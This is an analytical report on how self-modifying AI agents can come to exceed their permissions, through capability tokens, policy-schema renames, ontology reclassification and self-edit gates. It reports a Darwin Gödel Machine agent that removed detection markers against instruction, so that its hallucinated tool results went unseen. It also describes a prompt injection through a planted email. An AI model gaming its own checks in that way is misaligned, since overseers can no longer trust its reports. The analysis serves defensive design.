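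A list of approved tools does not help if it includes an interpreter, a tool that runs whatever program it receives as data. The agent can then run a dangerous program while requesting only approved tools. The composition argument is still true, but it offers no protection because the agent's original scope already included everything the interpreter can do.

Real agents have limited memory and time. Franco and Gershenson show that these limits make safety decidable, but deciding it can still be PSPACE-complete, as it was for the access matrix without creation. A verifier that can only observe the agent's responses has an even harder task. If the context holds L numbers, each from 0 to B, the verifier may need to examine (B + 1)ᴸ + L − 1 contexts, which is 10,000,000,009 for ten single-digit numbers.

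These results concern the worst case, and they limit prediction more than enforcement. A payment server can refuse a 300-dollar refund without predicting anything about the agent that requested it. Franco and Gershenson prove that no automatic filter can block every program with a given dangerous behaviour while allowing all the others. A filter can still block every dangerous program if it also rejects some harmless ones.

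### L3M's tokens and sealed programs

L3M, an agent system from Amazon, makes that trade. Eisenach and colleagues wrote it in Lean 4, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. Each agent has a grant, a record of its permissions that it cannot edit. When the agent starts, L3M creates a capability token for each kind of access the grant allows. The file token lists the folders the agent may change, and the network token lists the hosts it may contact. Every operation on the outside world takes a token as an argument, and only the module that defines a kind of token can create one. An agent without a network token therefore has no tool for fetching a web page, and L3M never has to refuse a request to fetch one.

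An agent adds a tool by writing what L3M calls a sealed program. In one of the paper's examples, the program counts the TODO comments in a project, and it becomes one of the agent's tools the next time the agent starts. As in most languages, a program's type states what data it takes and returns, but in L3M the type is also a permission request, because the program is limited to the kinds of access its type declares. The TODO counter declares only reading files, so a person can see what it might access without reading its code.

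L3M makes three checks before it offers the program to the model:

- The seal: the file must be a single expression that defines no recursive functions of its own, creates no tokens and uses nothing that Lean marks as unsafe. L3M checks the file's form before processing it further, because processing Lean code can itself run code.
- The type: the program can act only through eleven kinds of access, and only through those it has declared. If it fetches a web page without declaring network access, it does not compile.
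- The surface: the declared access must be of a kind that L3M allows to programs, and the agent must already hold tokens that cover it.

Neither the checks nor L3M's decision about whether to review a call depends on the tool's name. But the bound comes from the tokens, not from the tools the agent already had. In the code printed in the paper, the built-in web tool always sends a GET request, which normally only reads a page, but the underlying operation lets the caller choose the type of request. A sealed program might therefore send an allowed host a type of request that no built-in tool sends.

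Eisenach and colleagues sum up the design as "Capability grows; authority does not." By authority they mean what the grant allows, which is closer to what Miller and Shapiro call permission. Suppose L3M had a token that allowed refunds of up to 200 dollars each, only to the customer's original card. A program that tried to pay another account would fail, whatever its author called it. The batch program would pass all three checks and could still refund 100,000 dollars in total, because each refund would be within the token's scope.

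### The bound on child agents

A sealed program can also start other agents. If those agents could have wider permissions than their parent, the program could easily use them to get around the tokens. When an agent asks to start a child agent, L3M looks up the parent's grant in its own records and refuses any request that exceeds it, rather than trimming the request to fit. An agent also cannot issue a grant to itself.

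The parent also lends the child part of its budget, which L3M calls fuel and counts in model calls. For each batch of loans,

sum of the children's limits + what the parent has left ≤ the parent's limit

A parent with 100 model calls could lend 40 to one child and 30 to another. It would then have 30 left, so L3M would refuse a request to lend 50 more.

A descendant's grant stays within that of the first agent in its line, plus access to the mailboxes and Git branches of the agents in between. Eisenach and colleagues had to allow for this extra access because a child receives access to its parent's own branches, which the parent's stored grant doesn't list. A grandparent can give a grandchild more permissions than the parent has, because L3M compares a new grant with the grant of whoever issues it. The theorem no longer applies once a person has issued a new grant partway down the tree.

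### What is proved and what is assumed

| Status | Claim |
|---|---|
| Proved | L3M creates no token that the grant does not cover |
| Proved | A child's grant does not exceed its parent's when the child starts |
| Proved | An admitted program directly names only permitted functions and constants |
| Enforced when L3M is built, not proved | Only a token's own module can create it |
| Argued and tested, not proved | The three checks together confine a malicious program |
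| Assumed | Lean's compiler, Linux and the code that carries out each operation work correctly |

The most important claim for a tool-writing agent is that the three checks confine a malicious program, and this is one of the claims that has not been proved. The theorem about admitted programs covers only the functions a program names directly, and L3M trusts what those functions do in turn. There is also no proof that a malicious program can't affect the computer while L3M is loading it, so an attacker who controls what the agent writes could target that step even if the finished tool never runs. The guarantees also exclude agents whose grant includes an unsandboxed shell, and they depend on a person first choosing a sensible grant.

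Agents solved fewer tasks under these restrictions. Eisenach and colleagues gave agents 37 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line problems, with three attempts at each. L3M agents with a shell solved 41.7% of the tasks. Claude Code, a commercial coding agent, solved 59.5% with its permission checks turned off, although L3M's designers had not yet tuned their system for performance. L3M agents that had only tools whose effects can be undone by L3M or are limited by a token solved 27.0%, or 24.3% if they couldn't write their own programs. Self-written tools therefore added about three percentage points, but the test had too few tasks to give that difference much weight.

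### A budget that counts model calls

L3M's fuel limits how often agents call the model, and sealed programs are partly a way to avoid those calls. In the paper's example, an agent writes a program that reads every file in a project and then calls the model once to reason about the summary. Running the program uses no fuel, however many files it reads, but any child agents it starts use fuel when they call the model.

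Limiting an agent's fuel is therefore a poor way to limit how much money it can pay out. With 50 model calls and one refund per call, the retailer's agent could refund at most $10,000. With 50 calls to a program that issues 500 refunds per call, it could refund up to $5 million, provided the retailer had enough orders to refund.

The seal rules out some runaway programs. Lean normally accepts a recursive function only if it can establish that the function terminates, and L3M rejects functions marked `partial`, which skip that test, so a program that loops forever would probably fail admission. But a loop over a long list does terminate, and it can issue many refunds before it finishes. Eisenach and colleagues offer no theorem about running time and treat denial of service as out of scope.

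They also mention budgets in bytes, which would be little help here. If a refund request takes 300 bytes, 500 of them take 150 kilobytes, less than many product photos. The limit has to be in dollars, and it has to be enforced at a point that every refund passes through and no agent can edit. The retailer could keep a running total in the refund handler and refuse anything beyond 4,000 dollars a day. The handler would need to update the total and commit the payment as one step, or two batches running at the same time could both spend the same remaining amount. This limit would stop the mistaken batch after 20 refunds, and it would also apply to any tool the agent wrote later.

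## How editing a data schema or ontology changes which rules apply

A rule that names `issue_refund` doesn't cover a new tool that also pays refunds. The retailer can close that gap by writing the rule for a category instead, so that an employee must sign off on every refund over 200 dollars, whichever tool issues it. But the rule then depends on how refunds are defined in the ontology, so an edit to the ontology can exempt a payment, as happened when goodwill payments were reclassified as discounts. Rules that test a field in a record depend on the data schema in the same way.

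### A store credit that stops being a refund

Suppose the agent has a second tool, `issue_credit`, which adds store credit to a customer's balance. The ontology lists store credit as a kind of refund. When the agent requests a credit of 450 dollars, the approval software therefore classifies it as a refund over 200 dollars and holds the request until an employee signs off.

A program that maintains the ontology then finds that the monthly refund total never matches the bank statement, because issuing store credit takes no money out of the retailer's account. It makes the totals match by moving store credit from "refund" to "promotion". This is a sensible accounting correction, but the sign-off rule covered store credit only because it was classed as a refund, so the next 450-dollar credit goes out without sign-off. A reviewer who compares the rule's text before and after the edit will find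 no difference.

Taking a payment out of a restricted category widens what the agent can do, and so does moving one into a category that some other rule permits. The retailer could detect both by holding the rules fixed and comparing the decisions. Let D(O) be the set of requests that go ahead without sign-off when the software uses ontology O. An edit from O to O′ is free of widening, as far as these rules go, if

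D(O′) ⊆ D(O)

The 450-dollar credit is in D(O′) but not in D(O), so the edit fails. The test requires the same kind of inclusion between sets of decisions that Ameur and colleagues require between tool schemas.

A common automatic test for ontologies, which checks for logical contradictions, would pass the edit because "store credit is a promotion" contradicts nothing. Tzitzikas, Ntarmos and colleagues (2026) warn in *Towards Trustworthy AI Agents through Ontologies, Knowledge Graphs and Agent Memory Management* that consistency alone does not establish that an action is acceptable. They also say that agents that change themselves must preserve the ontology's constraints, but list this as an open challenge.

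Categories can also determine which tools an agent finds. Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Ontology-Constrained Neural Reasoning in Enterprise Agentic Systems*, describe a business platform that tags each skill with the industries it serves. A skill is available only if its quality score meets the strictest threshold among its tags:

quality(skill) ≥ the highest threshold of any domain the skill belongs to

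If the threshold is 0.9 for finance and 0.7 for retail, a skill that scores 0.8 and carries both tags stays hidden. If someone deletes the finance tag, the skill appears, although nobody has improved it or lowered a threshold. Tuan and Sanyal call their rule a formal safety guarantee, but it depends on the tags being correct. They propose that experts approve any concept before an agent adds it to the ontology, but they have not yet built that step.

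### A field with a new name

The second example concerns the orders table, which has a true-or-false field, `under_review`, for orders that the fraud team is investigating. The retailer writes its access rules in Cedar, an open-source policy language from Amazon Web Services (AWS):

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"issue_refund", resource)
when { context.amount <= 200 };

forbid (principal, action == Action::"issue_refund", resource)
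when { resource.under_review };
```

An agent tidying the data schema renames the field `under_review` to `fraud_hold` in the schema and in every record. The `forbid` rule still checks for `under_review`, which no order has any more.

The effect depends on how the policy engine treats missing data. According to Cedar's security guide, the engine refuses a request unless some `permit` rule applies, and a single `forbid` rule that applies overrides every `permit`. But the engine ignores any rule that produces an error. The `forbid` rule now produces an error and the `permit` rule still applies, so the agent can refund an order during a fraud investigation.

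The retailer could have written the same policy in other ways, with different results:

| How the retailer wrote the fraud condition | What the engine does after the rename | 80-dollar refund on an order under investigation | 80-dollar refund on an ordinary order |
|---|---|---|---|
| As a separate `forbid` rule | Ignores the `forbid` rule because of an error | Allowed | Allowed |
| As a separate `forbid` rule that first checks whether the field exists | Finds that the condition is false | Allowed, with no error to notice | Allowed |
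| Inside the `permit` rule, as `!resource.under_review` | Ignores the `permit` rule because of an error | Refused | Refused |

In engineering terms, the first two versions fail open and the third fails closed. Failing closed is safer financially but worse for customers, because every refund stops until someone repairs the rule. People do at least notice the failure quickly. The existence check in the second version is good practice for optional fields, but here it hides the problem.

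Some engines can check each request against a schema before deciding. In Cerbos' *Attribute schema*, a tutorial for a different policy engine, the server refuses to let a user read a contact because the request lacks the required field `active`. This check would help if the retailer had renamed the field in its records but not in the schema. After the edit above, the records and the schema match and only the rule is out of date, so the request would pass the check.

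### What a schema check catches

Cedar also has a validator that checks the rules themselves against a schema, which lists the entity types, their fields and the actions that apply to them. According to Cedar's validation guide, the validator reports misspelled or unknown types, actions and fields, comparisons between a number and a string, and optional fields that a rule reads without first checking that they exist. It also warns about conditions that can never be true. If run against the new schema, it would report an error in the first and third versions of the fraud rule and a warning in the second.

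Cedar's developers have used the proof checker Lean to prove that a policy which passes validation will not produce most kinds of error on requests that match the schema. The exceptions include arithmetic overflow and references to entities that don't exist. The proof applies to a policy and the schema it was validated against, so after a schema edit the guarantee may no longer hold for policies validated earlier. Cedar's guide recommends reviewing those policies, but the engine does not validate them when it evaluates a request, so someone has to run the validator again.

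Hosted services may not recheck existing rules when a schema changes. AWS warns in *PutSchema*, the reference page for changing a schema in Amazon Verified Permissions, that a new schema applies only to policies submitted after the change and that the service does not re-evaluate existing ones. A retailer could rename a field that a fraud rule uses, see the new schema accepted, and be left with a rule that no longer works.

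For agents, the schema can change without anyone meaning to edit it. In March 2026, AWS released a service that applies Cedar policies to an agent's tool calls at a gateway outside the agent's code (*Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*). According to AWS's *Schema constraints*, the service generates the Cedar schema from the gateway's list of MCP tools. If a payment company renames its tool's `amount` argument, the names a retailer's rules can use also change.

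The service can also write policies from plain-language instructions. According to the AWS security blog, it first validates each policy against the generated schema. A program then turns the policy into a mathematical formula to check whether it allows everything, refuses everything or contains impossible conditions.

A policy can pass checks of this kind and still have the wrong meaning. In AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, a sample policy meant to limit refunds to "$500 or less" tests whether the amount is `< 500`, so it refuses a refund of exactly $500. Like the intended version, it is well formed and neither allows nor refuses everything.

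The store credit edit gets past the validator for the same reason. Cedar lets developers arrange entities in groups and write a rule for a whole group. Before and after the edit, "refund" is a valid group and store credit is a valid action. The rule also still applies to card refunds, so the validator doesn't warn that its condition is never true. Reusing an old name causes a similar problem. Suppose the retailer later adds a field called `under_review` for orders whose product review awaits moderation. The old fraud rule passes validation again, because the field exists and has the right type, but it now blocks refunds on those orders. Cedar's security guide similarly warns that if a new employee receives a former employee's username, any rules left over for that name apply to the new employee.

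### Three systems that revise their own ontologies

In the store credit example, the program edited the ontology to get better answers, and systems that edit their ontologies for this purpose already exist. *EvoOntology* (Chong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that answers questions about data and keeps an edit to its ontology whenever the edit raises a test score. *AgentOnto* (Pan, Zuo and colleagues, 2027) also tests answers that an edit should not change. *SecureGARD* (Xiong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses an ontology to decide which tool calls may run, so it sets an outer limit that edits cannot change.

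| System | What software may edit | What an edit must pass | What the test measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvoOntology | Content, schema and tools | A minimum gain in score on validation tasks | Answers to data questions |
| AgentOnto | Entities, definitions of business metrics, links to the database | Every correction check and every retention check | Answers, and the decision whether to answer |
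| SecureGARD | Rules that link actions to the conditions they need or create | Tests of evidence, consistency, protected conclusions and validation cases | Whether an action should wait or go ahead |

### EvoOntology and the score that decides

EvoOntology runs as an MCP server with three layers. The content layer holds concepts, their links to database columns, constraints on their use and the evidence for them. The schema layer determines what kinds of entry the content may contain. The tool layer holds the tools with which an agent searches the ontology. After a builder agent has written a first version, a second agent reads records of past tasks, traces each recurring failure to one layer and proposes an edit to that layer alone. The software runs the data agent on the same validation tasks with each version and keeps the edit if

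score(new ontology) − score(old ontology) ≥ τ

where τ is the required margin.

Agents with an edited ontology were more accurate than the same agents without one. Across six models, accuracy over a whole session rose by an average of 17.8 percentage points on DDR-Bench, a test of open-ended research in company filings, and by 7.4 points on BIRD, which tests database queries. For four of the models, Chong and colleagues also measured the effect of the first version and the later edits separately. Average accuracy on DDR-Bench was 69.5% with no ontology, 81.8% with the first version and 89.5% after the edits. When the software accepted every proposed edit, accuracy was 78.3%, lower than with the unedited first version.

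The score condition does not test permissions, even though the editing agent may add, change and remove tools, and tool edits produced 57% of the accumulated gain. In these benchmarks the agent only answers questions and the tools only search the ontology, so the omission had little chance to do harm. The omission would matter if a company let its approval software read the same ontology. The store credit edit makes answers about refund totals correct, which would count in its favour, but the score would not reflect the lost sign-off.

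A company that uses more than one model faces a further complication. Chong and colleagues let each of four models develop its own ontology from the same starting point. Any two of the resulting ontologies shared at most 62% of their combined concepts. This may overstate the difference, since different names can stand for similar concepts. Still, if the retailer's rules depended on each agent's own ontology, one rule about refunds could cover different payments depending on which model handled the complaint.

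### AgentOnto and the answers that must not change

AgentOnto starts from confirmed feedback, such as a corrected definition of a sales figure. It makes a targeted edit to the ontology and then runs two sets of sample requests. Correction checks cover answers that should change, and retention checks cover answers that should stay the same. Each check specifies the expected result and the expected decision, which is to carry out the analysis, ask the user to clarify, or report that the data can't support the request. AgentOnto adopts the edit if both sets pass and otherwise keeps the old ontology.

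Pan and colleagues tested this with 22 corrections to an ontology for air-quality data. AgentOnto made all 22 updates correctly. It also answered three sets of 29 requests without error: those whose answers should have changed, those whose answers should not have changed, and related requests that the corrections should have helped with. Storing the feedback as text for the model to read fixed 89.7% of the targeted requests, and between 10% and 14% of the answers that had been right before were wrong afterwards. But even with the ontology unchanged, only 22 of the 29 earlier answers came out the same, because the model's analysis varied from run to run. The samples are small, so AgentOnto's perfect result is only encouraging. If its true failure rate were 10%, it would still get 29 out of 29 right about one time in twenty.

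The retailer could use a retention check to protect the sign-off rule. If it added "a 450-dollar store credit waits for an employee" to the list of outcomes that must not change, the edit that moved store credit would fail. AgentOnto's own checks cover analytical answers, so the retailer would have to extend them to approval decisions. Someone would also have to think of store credit before the edit, since a retention check protects only the cases it lists. AgentOnto derives its checks itself during its preparation phase, from problems it has found in practice tasks. If the system has no information about the sign-off rule, it is unlikely to write a check for it.

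With such a check in place, the accounting correction would conflict with the sign-off rule, which requires store credit to count as a refund. A single "refund" category can't satisfy both, so the retailer would need two categories, one for money that leaves the bank and one for anything of value given back to a customer, with the sign-off rule attached to the second.

### SecureGARD and the fixed boundary

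SecureGARD first translates each tool call into a general action, such as "send email", so that one rule can cover many tools. Its ontology links actions to states of the world with four relations. An action may require a state, establish it, invalidate it or observe it. The software keeps a separate list of the facts it has verified during the current task and compares the two:

missing = states the action requires − states the software has verified

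| Condition | Decision |
|---|---|
| The action violates the execution boundary | Forbidden |
| The action is within the boundary, and something is missing | Waiting |
| The action is within the boundary, and nothing is missing | Ready |

The execution boundary comes from the user's request, the tools' capabilities and the origin of each argument. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks an agent to send a payroll file to Dora, and a planted email gives an attacker's address and says it has already been verified. Sending requires a verified recipient, and the email's own claim doesn't count as verification, so the call is put on hold. The agent then finds a conflicting address for Dora in the contacts, and the decision changes to forbidden.

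A language model proposes changes to the ontology before deployment, from records of training tasks. It may use only the four relations and a fixed list of actions and states. Each change then has to pass four tests:

- The evidence for it comes from several independent tasks.
- The new ontology contains no contradiction.
- A list of protected conclusions still follows from it.
- It agrees with validation cases that the model has not seen.

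The software picks the smallest change that passes. It then freezes the ontology, and only the verified facts and the record of progress can change during live tasks.

No attack succeeded in the main tests, which used two models and three prompt injection benchmarks. On one benchmark, edits that added 24 rules learned from another benchmark lowered the attack success rate from 4.3% to zero, while the share of ordinary tasks completed fell slightly, from 36.5% to 34.8%. The whole system can reduce task completion much more. On AgentDyn, whose tasks involve unfamiliar tools, one model completed 73.3% of ordinary tasks without protection and 26.7% with it.

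The ontology was only part of the defence. SecureGARD also cleans the results that tools return, and it altered at least one result in 421 of 477 attacked runs on AgentDojo. The agent still took an action in line with the attacker's aims in 26 runs, but none of them achieved the attacker's goal. With reasoning about required states switched off, only one attack in 477 succeeded (0.21%).

### Whether reclassification still matters

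The fixed vocabulary rules out the store credit edit in its original form, because the model that proposes changes can link existing actions to existing states but cannot move an action from one category to another. This is a stronger protection than a performance test because it doesn't depend on anyone foreseeing the case.

Categories still matter at the first step, when the software translates a call into an action. SecureGARD's relations can't yet express conditions such as "over 200 dollars", so the retailer would define a "large refund" action that requires an employee's approval. If the software translates a 450-dollar call to `issue_credit` as "promotion", the approval requirement doesn't apply and the call is treated as ready. The boundary check might still stop the call, but it also uses the translated action. Xiong and colleagues tested attacks that arrive in tool results, but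 not deliberate changes to the translation. They also left out the part of one benchmark that poisons an agent's stored memory.

The permitted edits could also let more actions through without moving the boundary. Deleting "large refund requires approval" would change a call from waiting to ready. The test of protected conclusions would catch this if the requirement were on the protected list. Adding a rule can have the same effect. Suppose the model proposes a rule that "ask the customer to confirm" establishes "approval". The next time a customer confirms, the software records an approval and the refund goes ahead.

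The protected list can't catch that addition by itself. In the kind of logic SecureGARD uses, adding a statement never removes a conclusion, so everything on the list still follows. The test for contradictions would catch the addition only if the ontology already ruled out customers as a source of approval. Otherwise the retailer depends on the evidence and the validation cases. Xiong and colleagues report that their 24 additions passed all six regression checks, but six is a small number of checks for an ontology that determines what may run.

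Xiong and colleagues state that edits cannot enlarge the agent's authorised action space. This is true by their definition, because every action in these examples was inside the boundary from the start. But if a refund that used to wait for sign-off now proceeds without it, the agent can cause an effect it could not cause before. The retailer would do better to put the sign-off rule in the boundary and state it in terms of the tool and the amount, because the boundary, like Zhang and Zhang's monitor, would need its own fixed definition of a refund.

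### Ontological crises

An agent's goals depend on its ontology just as rules do. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), de Blanc considers what happens when an agent's goal refers to objects in its model of the world and the agent then adopts a better model. For example, an agent might aim to keep a room at a certain temperature, which it understands as the movement of atoms. If it adopts a quantum model with no clearly defined atoms, its goal no longer refers to anything. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis and argues that the agent can't plan until it has translated the goal into the new model. The LessWrong entry *ontological crisis* adds the concern that such changes might go undetected until something goes wrong.

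One way out is to define the goal by what the agent perceives, such as a reward signal, since its senses stay the same when its model changes. De Blanc rejects this because people care about the world and not the signal, which the agent might learn to manipulate. The alternative is to build a map, φ, from each state in the new model to states in the old one. If U gives the value of each old state, then the value of a new state is

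U′(new state) = the average of U over the old states that φ assigns to it, weighted by probability

To find φ, de Blanc assumes that both models have a finite number of states. For each action x, a table Tˣ gives the probability of moving from one state to another, and a table A gives the probability of each observation in each state. A second map, written φ⁻¹, leads from old states to new ones. A good pair of maps lets each model stand in for the other. To predict the effect of an action in the new model, one can translate the state into the old model, predict there, and translate back. The method looks for the maps that minimise the total error:

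Σₓ [ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) ] + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

The subscripts 0 and 1 mark the old and new models. D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one set of probabilities predicts another and is zero when they match. The last two terms follow de Blanc's description in words rather than his printed formula, which has an extra factor in each term that would make the tables the wrong sizes to multiply.

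De Blanc tried this on an agent in a corridor. The agent believes that the corridor has four cells, and its goal is to stand in the last one on the right. It can move left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it learns that there are five cells. A simple search, run ten times from random starting points, produced this map at its best:

| New cell | Old cell |
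|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with a probability of about one half each |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 |

The fifth cell gets a value of 1 and the others get 0, so the agent still heads for the right-hand end, as it should. The uncertain middle cell doesn't affect this goal. If the old cells had been worth 0, 1, 2 and 3, the new ones would be worth about 0, 1, 1.5, 2 and 3.

De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and impractical for large ontologies. The method assumes that the agent's possible actions and observations never change, so it does not cover an agent that gains a tool. The search also stopped at several different answers, so the translated goal can depend on where the search began.

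Applying the idea to rules raises two further problems. First, a goal can use an average over the old categories, but a sign-off rule must give a yes or a no, and classing a payment as "half a refund" doesn't settle which. A cautious retailer would require sign-off if any of the matching old categories required it. Second, the method deliberately ignores names and looks only at how states behave. If two kinds of payment have identical effects in the agent's model and differ only in who has to approve them, the map could confuse them.

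Unlike de Blanc's agent, the retailer doesn't have to search for the map, because whoever moves store credit to "promotion" knows where it came from. The retailer could record the map with the edit and have the approval software look up the old category until someone approves a new rule. A 450-dollar credit would then still count as a refund for sign-off, and the fraud rule could still use `fraud_hold` to find the right field.

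### Agents that agree on a vocabulary

When two companies' agents exchange data, they may not know how their categories correspond. In *Automated Agent-to-Agent Ontology Reconciliation for Cognitive Network Management Systems*, Janz, Yu and colleagues (2026) propose that the agents explain their terms to each other, agree on correspondences and produce a translator. The translator is ordinary code that converts later messages without a language model. The proposal concerns telephone and data networks and is an Internet-Draft, a working paper with no official standing.

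When one agent uses a concept that another lacks, the second agent can refuse the concept, apply a fixed policy, ask a person, or add the concept to its own ontology. Janz and colleagues prefer adding the concept where the descriptions are good enough, and would ask people only about cases that neither a description nor a policy can settle. They also require that any extension of an ontology be suitably authorised and recorded for later audit. The authorisation need not come from a person, although they recommend human review for decisions with significant consequences.

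Janz and colleagues suggest testing the translator by sending messages through it and back, and checking that the original returns. Suppose the payment company's agent mentions a "goodwill adjustment", which the retailer's ontology doesn't have, and the retailer's agent adds it as a kind of promotion. Every message passes the test, because the translator converts the term in both directions without loss. But the test doesn't check whether a goodwill adjustment of 450 dollars should wait for an employee. Janz and colleagues acknowledge that a translation can be faithful in form and still wrong where the receiving system uses it. They offer three sketches of how the process might work, but no experiment.

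## Tests and automated judges that decide which edits are kept

Many systems try an edit on sample tasks and keep it if the results are good enough, as EvoOntology does with edits to its ontology. The test is only as reliable as its measurements, and an agent that can edit its own software may be able to edit the measurements too.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In Schmidhuber's theoretical Gödel machine, a program rewrites itself only after proving that the change is an improvement. Nobody can produce such proofs for most changes to real software, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced proof with testing. They started with one coding agent that had two tools, one to run shell commands and one to view and overwrite files. In each of 80 rounds, their system picked an existing version of the agent. That version read its own test logs, proposed a feature and edited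 its own code to add it. The new version then attempted 10 programming tasks, and more if it could still edit code.

The archive kept every version that still ran and could still edit code, whatever its score. Versions with high scores and few successors were the most likely to be chosen to produce more, but every version had some chance. This allowed the search to continue through weak versions, and two ancestors of the best agent scored below their own parents.

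The share of tasks solved rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real software repairs, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The language model stayed the same throughout, and some of the gain came from better tools. For example, one version swapped the command that overwrote a whole file for one that replaces a single exact passage. This gave the agent no new authority, because it could already change any file with a shell command. The researchers also ran every version in a sandbox with a time limit, so judging versions by performance alone overlooked less than it would for an agent that handles money.

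In a side experiment, one version of the agent got a perfect score by disabling the check. When its input was very long, the model sometimes wrote out a tool call and an invented result as plain text instead of calling the tool. The researchers scored each version from 0 to 2 on how well it avoided this. The agent's code put markers around real tool calls, and a separate program looked for copies of those markers in the model's text. The version that scored 2.0 had removed the markers, although it had been instructed not to change them. The model could still invent results, but the program could no longer detect them. The next-best version, which did reduce the problem, scored 1.67.

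The researchers had hidden the checking program from the agent, and they found that this kind of gaming was more frequent when it was visible. Hiding it was not enough here because the program depended on markers in code the agent could edit. Zhang and colleagues suggest giving such systems a part they cannot modify, which can evaluate and halt the rest.

Later designs mostly changed the search. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search with a measure taken across all of a version's descendants, and Live-SWE-Agent, which revises its tools while working on a task. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), the Hyperagents system can also edit the procedure by which it modifies itself. This lets the agent change more of its own system, but an overseer would want the tests and judges that decide which edits are kept to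 be harder for the agent to change.

### Replaying old cases

The agent in Tayebati and colleagues' Self-Healing Harness proposes rules for itself in plain language, but it cannot edit the evaluator, the gate, the stored test cases or the record of decisions. The harness does not govern edits to tools.

Suppose the retailer's agent keeps refunding whole orders when only one item arrived broken. A scoring service rates each turn and checks for scores that have stopped improving or have fallen well below their best. If a closer check confirms a failure, the harness saves the session as a test case and notifies the agent, which writes a candidate rule such as "Refund only the items the customer names". The harness then applies the rule and replays up to three saved failures and up to two protected cases, which are sessions saved with the measures on which they scored well.

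Let Δⱼ(sᵢ) be the change in measure *j* on session sᵢ, with every measure on a scale from 0 to 1. The harness keeps the rule if both conditions hold:

- Δ(target measure) ≥ 0.05 on at least one saved failure
- Δⱼ(sᵢ) > −0.05 for every measure on every replayed session

No improvement on the target, however large, makes up for a loss of 0.05 elsewhere.

Across 16 runs with four models and three benchmarks, agents proposed 2,306 rules and the harness kept 1,244. Of the 383 it rejected on replay, 172 had not fixed their target. The other 211 were the harmful repairs mentioned earlier, and a gate that checked only the target would have kept them. In one of the recorded regressions, task completion fell by 0.60.

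The number of harmful rules could be higher, because the harness replayed at most two protected cases each time. But some of the 211 may have been harmless, because language models' outputs vary from run to run and a dip of 0.05 on any measure in any session is enough for rejection. The researchers did not measure how often a rule would get the same verdict if it were tested again.

The gate is much weaker when it can't replay a session. On Terminal-Bench, replay would have required rebuilding the whole task environment for each rule, so the harness instead checked whether the failure returned in the next three sessions. That trial included no protected cases, and the harness rejected nothing in the four Terminal-Bench runs. The retailer would have a similar problem with refund sessions unless it had a test copy of the payment system.

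Average task scores were higher with the harness in all 16 comparisons, though only two of the differences were clearly larger than chance would produce. Tayebati and colleagues did not run a version that kept every proposed rule, so they can't tell how much of the gain came from the gate. The harness raised total costs by 72%, and runs took between 1.7 and 7 times as long.

Rules that pass one at a time can still do harm together. In one run, the average number of active rules grew from 13 in the first quarter to 70 in the last, while the agent's advantage over an unmodified agent fell from +0.017 to −0.016. The harness's second check replays saved cases under all the current rules, but it covers only cases that had once failed and detects only drops of at least 0.05 in a single case. The decline was smaller than that and spread over many tasks.

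The researchers also assume that the agent is not adversarial. They do not defend against an agent that stores its changes somewhere else, manipulates the evaluator or writes a rule whose harm none of the measures can detect.

### Measuring the judge

All these gates need a way to tell good results from bad ones, and often the judge is another language model. Wang and Qi therefore propose measuring the judge before relying on it. Their measure, verifier strength (σ), is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and those of a trusted reference. A σ of 1 means perfect agreement, and a judge that gives every result the same verdict gets 0.

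One language-model judge was tested on 80 attempts at airline customer-service tasks. Its verdicts were compared mainly with the results of a program that checked whether the database ended up in the correct state.

| | Reference: pass | Reference: fail |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: pass | 30 | 4 |
| Judge: fail | 8 | 38 |

σ = (30 × 38 − 4 × 8) / √(34 × 46 × 38 × 42) ≈ 0.70

The numbers under the square root are the row and column totals. All four wrong approvals were for attempts at the same task, so the evidence is weaker than 80 independent attempts would give, and the 95% interval runs from 0.36 to 1.00.

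A second verifier, which compared the agent's actions with a reference list, had almost the same strength, 0.67. But it made the opposite kind of mistake, passing 21% of failed attempts while the language model passed 10%. Only wrong approvals let bad edits through, so Wang and Qi recommend limiting them separately where they would be harmful. To show that a judge wrongly approves fewer than 5% of failed attempts, a company would need to test it on about 59 different tasks that the agent fails, and the judge would have to reject every attempt.

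Their best argument for measuring comes from a judge on their own platform that had seemed to work. It scored the diversity of data collected for training a model, so it gated weight updates, not tool edits. Its instructions were to lower the score when a few tasks supplied most of the examples. In the deployed configuration it returned 0.250 in all 40 runs, however unbalanced the data was, and it still did so when the researchers deleted every mention of imbalance from its instructions and input. They found a constant score in 9 of 37 configurations, and the judge never reported an error. All nine used the smallest of three models, which was also the model used in most of the 37. On identical inputs, the two larger models did respond to imbalance.

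A company can detect this with little effort by removing the property that a judge is supposed to assess and checking whether the score changes. Rewriting the instruction as a numeric limit also fixed the fault. When the researchers told the judge to give at most 0.10 if one task supplied more than half the examples, it did so in all 16 settings where the limit applied.

The experiment did not establish that a weaker judge lets worse edits through. The researchers flipped a growing share of the reference's verdicts and recorded which prompt edit each weakened judge would have picked. As judge strength fell to zero, the average loss in pass rate rose from 0 to 0.067, but with 20 test tasks a rise of that size could be due to chance. They estimate that a firm answer would take about 220 tasks. They also could not set a minimum judge strength that would suit every platform.

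### What an undo restores

Under the rule described earlier, an edit can go live unattended only if the judge is strong enough and the platform has kept the old version. Wang and Qi tested the second condition by comparing an agent's results on the same tasks before an edit and after its reversal. With no edit, 95% of test tasks had the same outcome when run twice. After a saved prompt was restored, 95% again matched their outcomes from before the edit, so as far as this comparison could measure, the old behaviour had returned.

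They then hid the old prompt and asked the optimiser to write an undo from scratch, as a platform would have to if it had kept no copy. It wrote three, which matched the original agent on 75%, 83% and 90% of the training tasks, whereas an unchanged agent matched itself 98% of the time. The gate rejected all three because their pass rates were lower than the original's. A regenerated undo can therefore fail, but the three were close rewrites of one another, so this tested only one approach.

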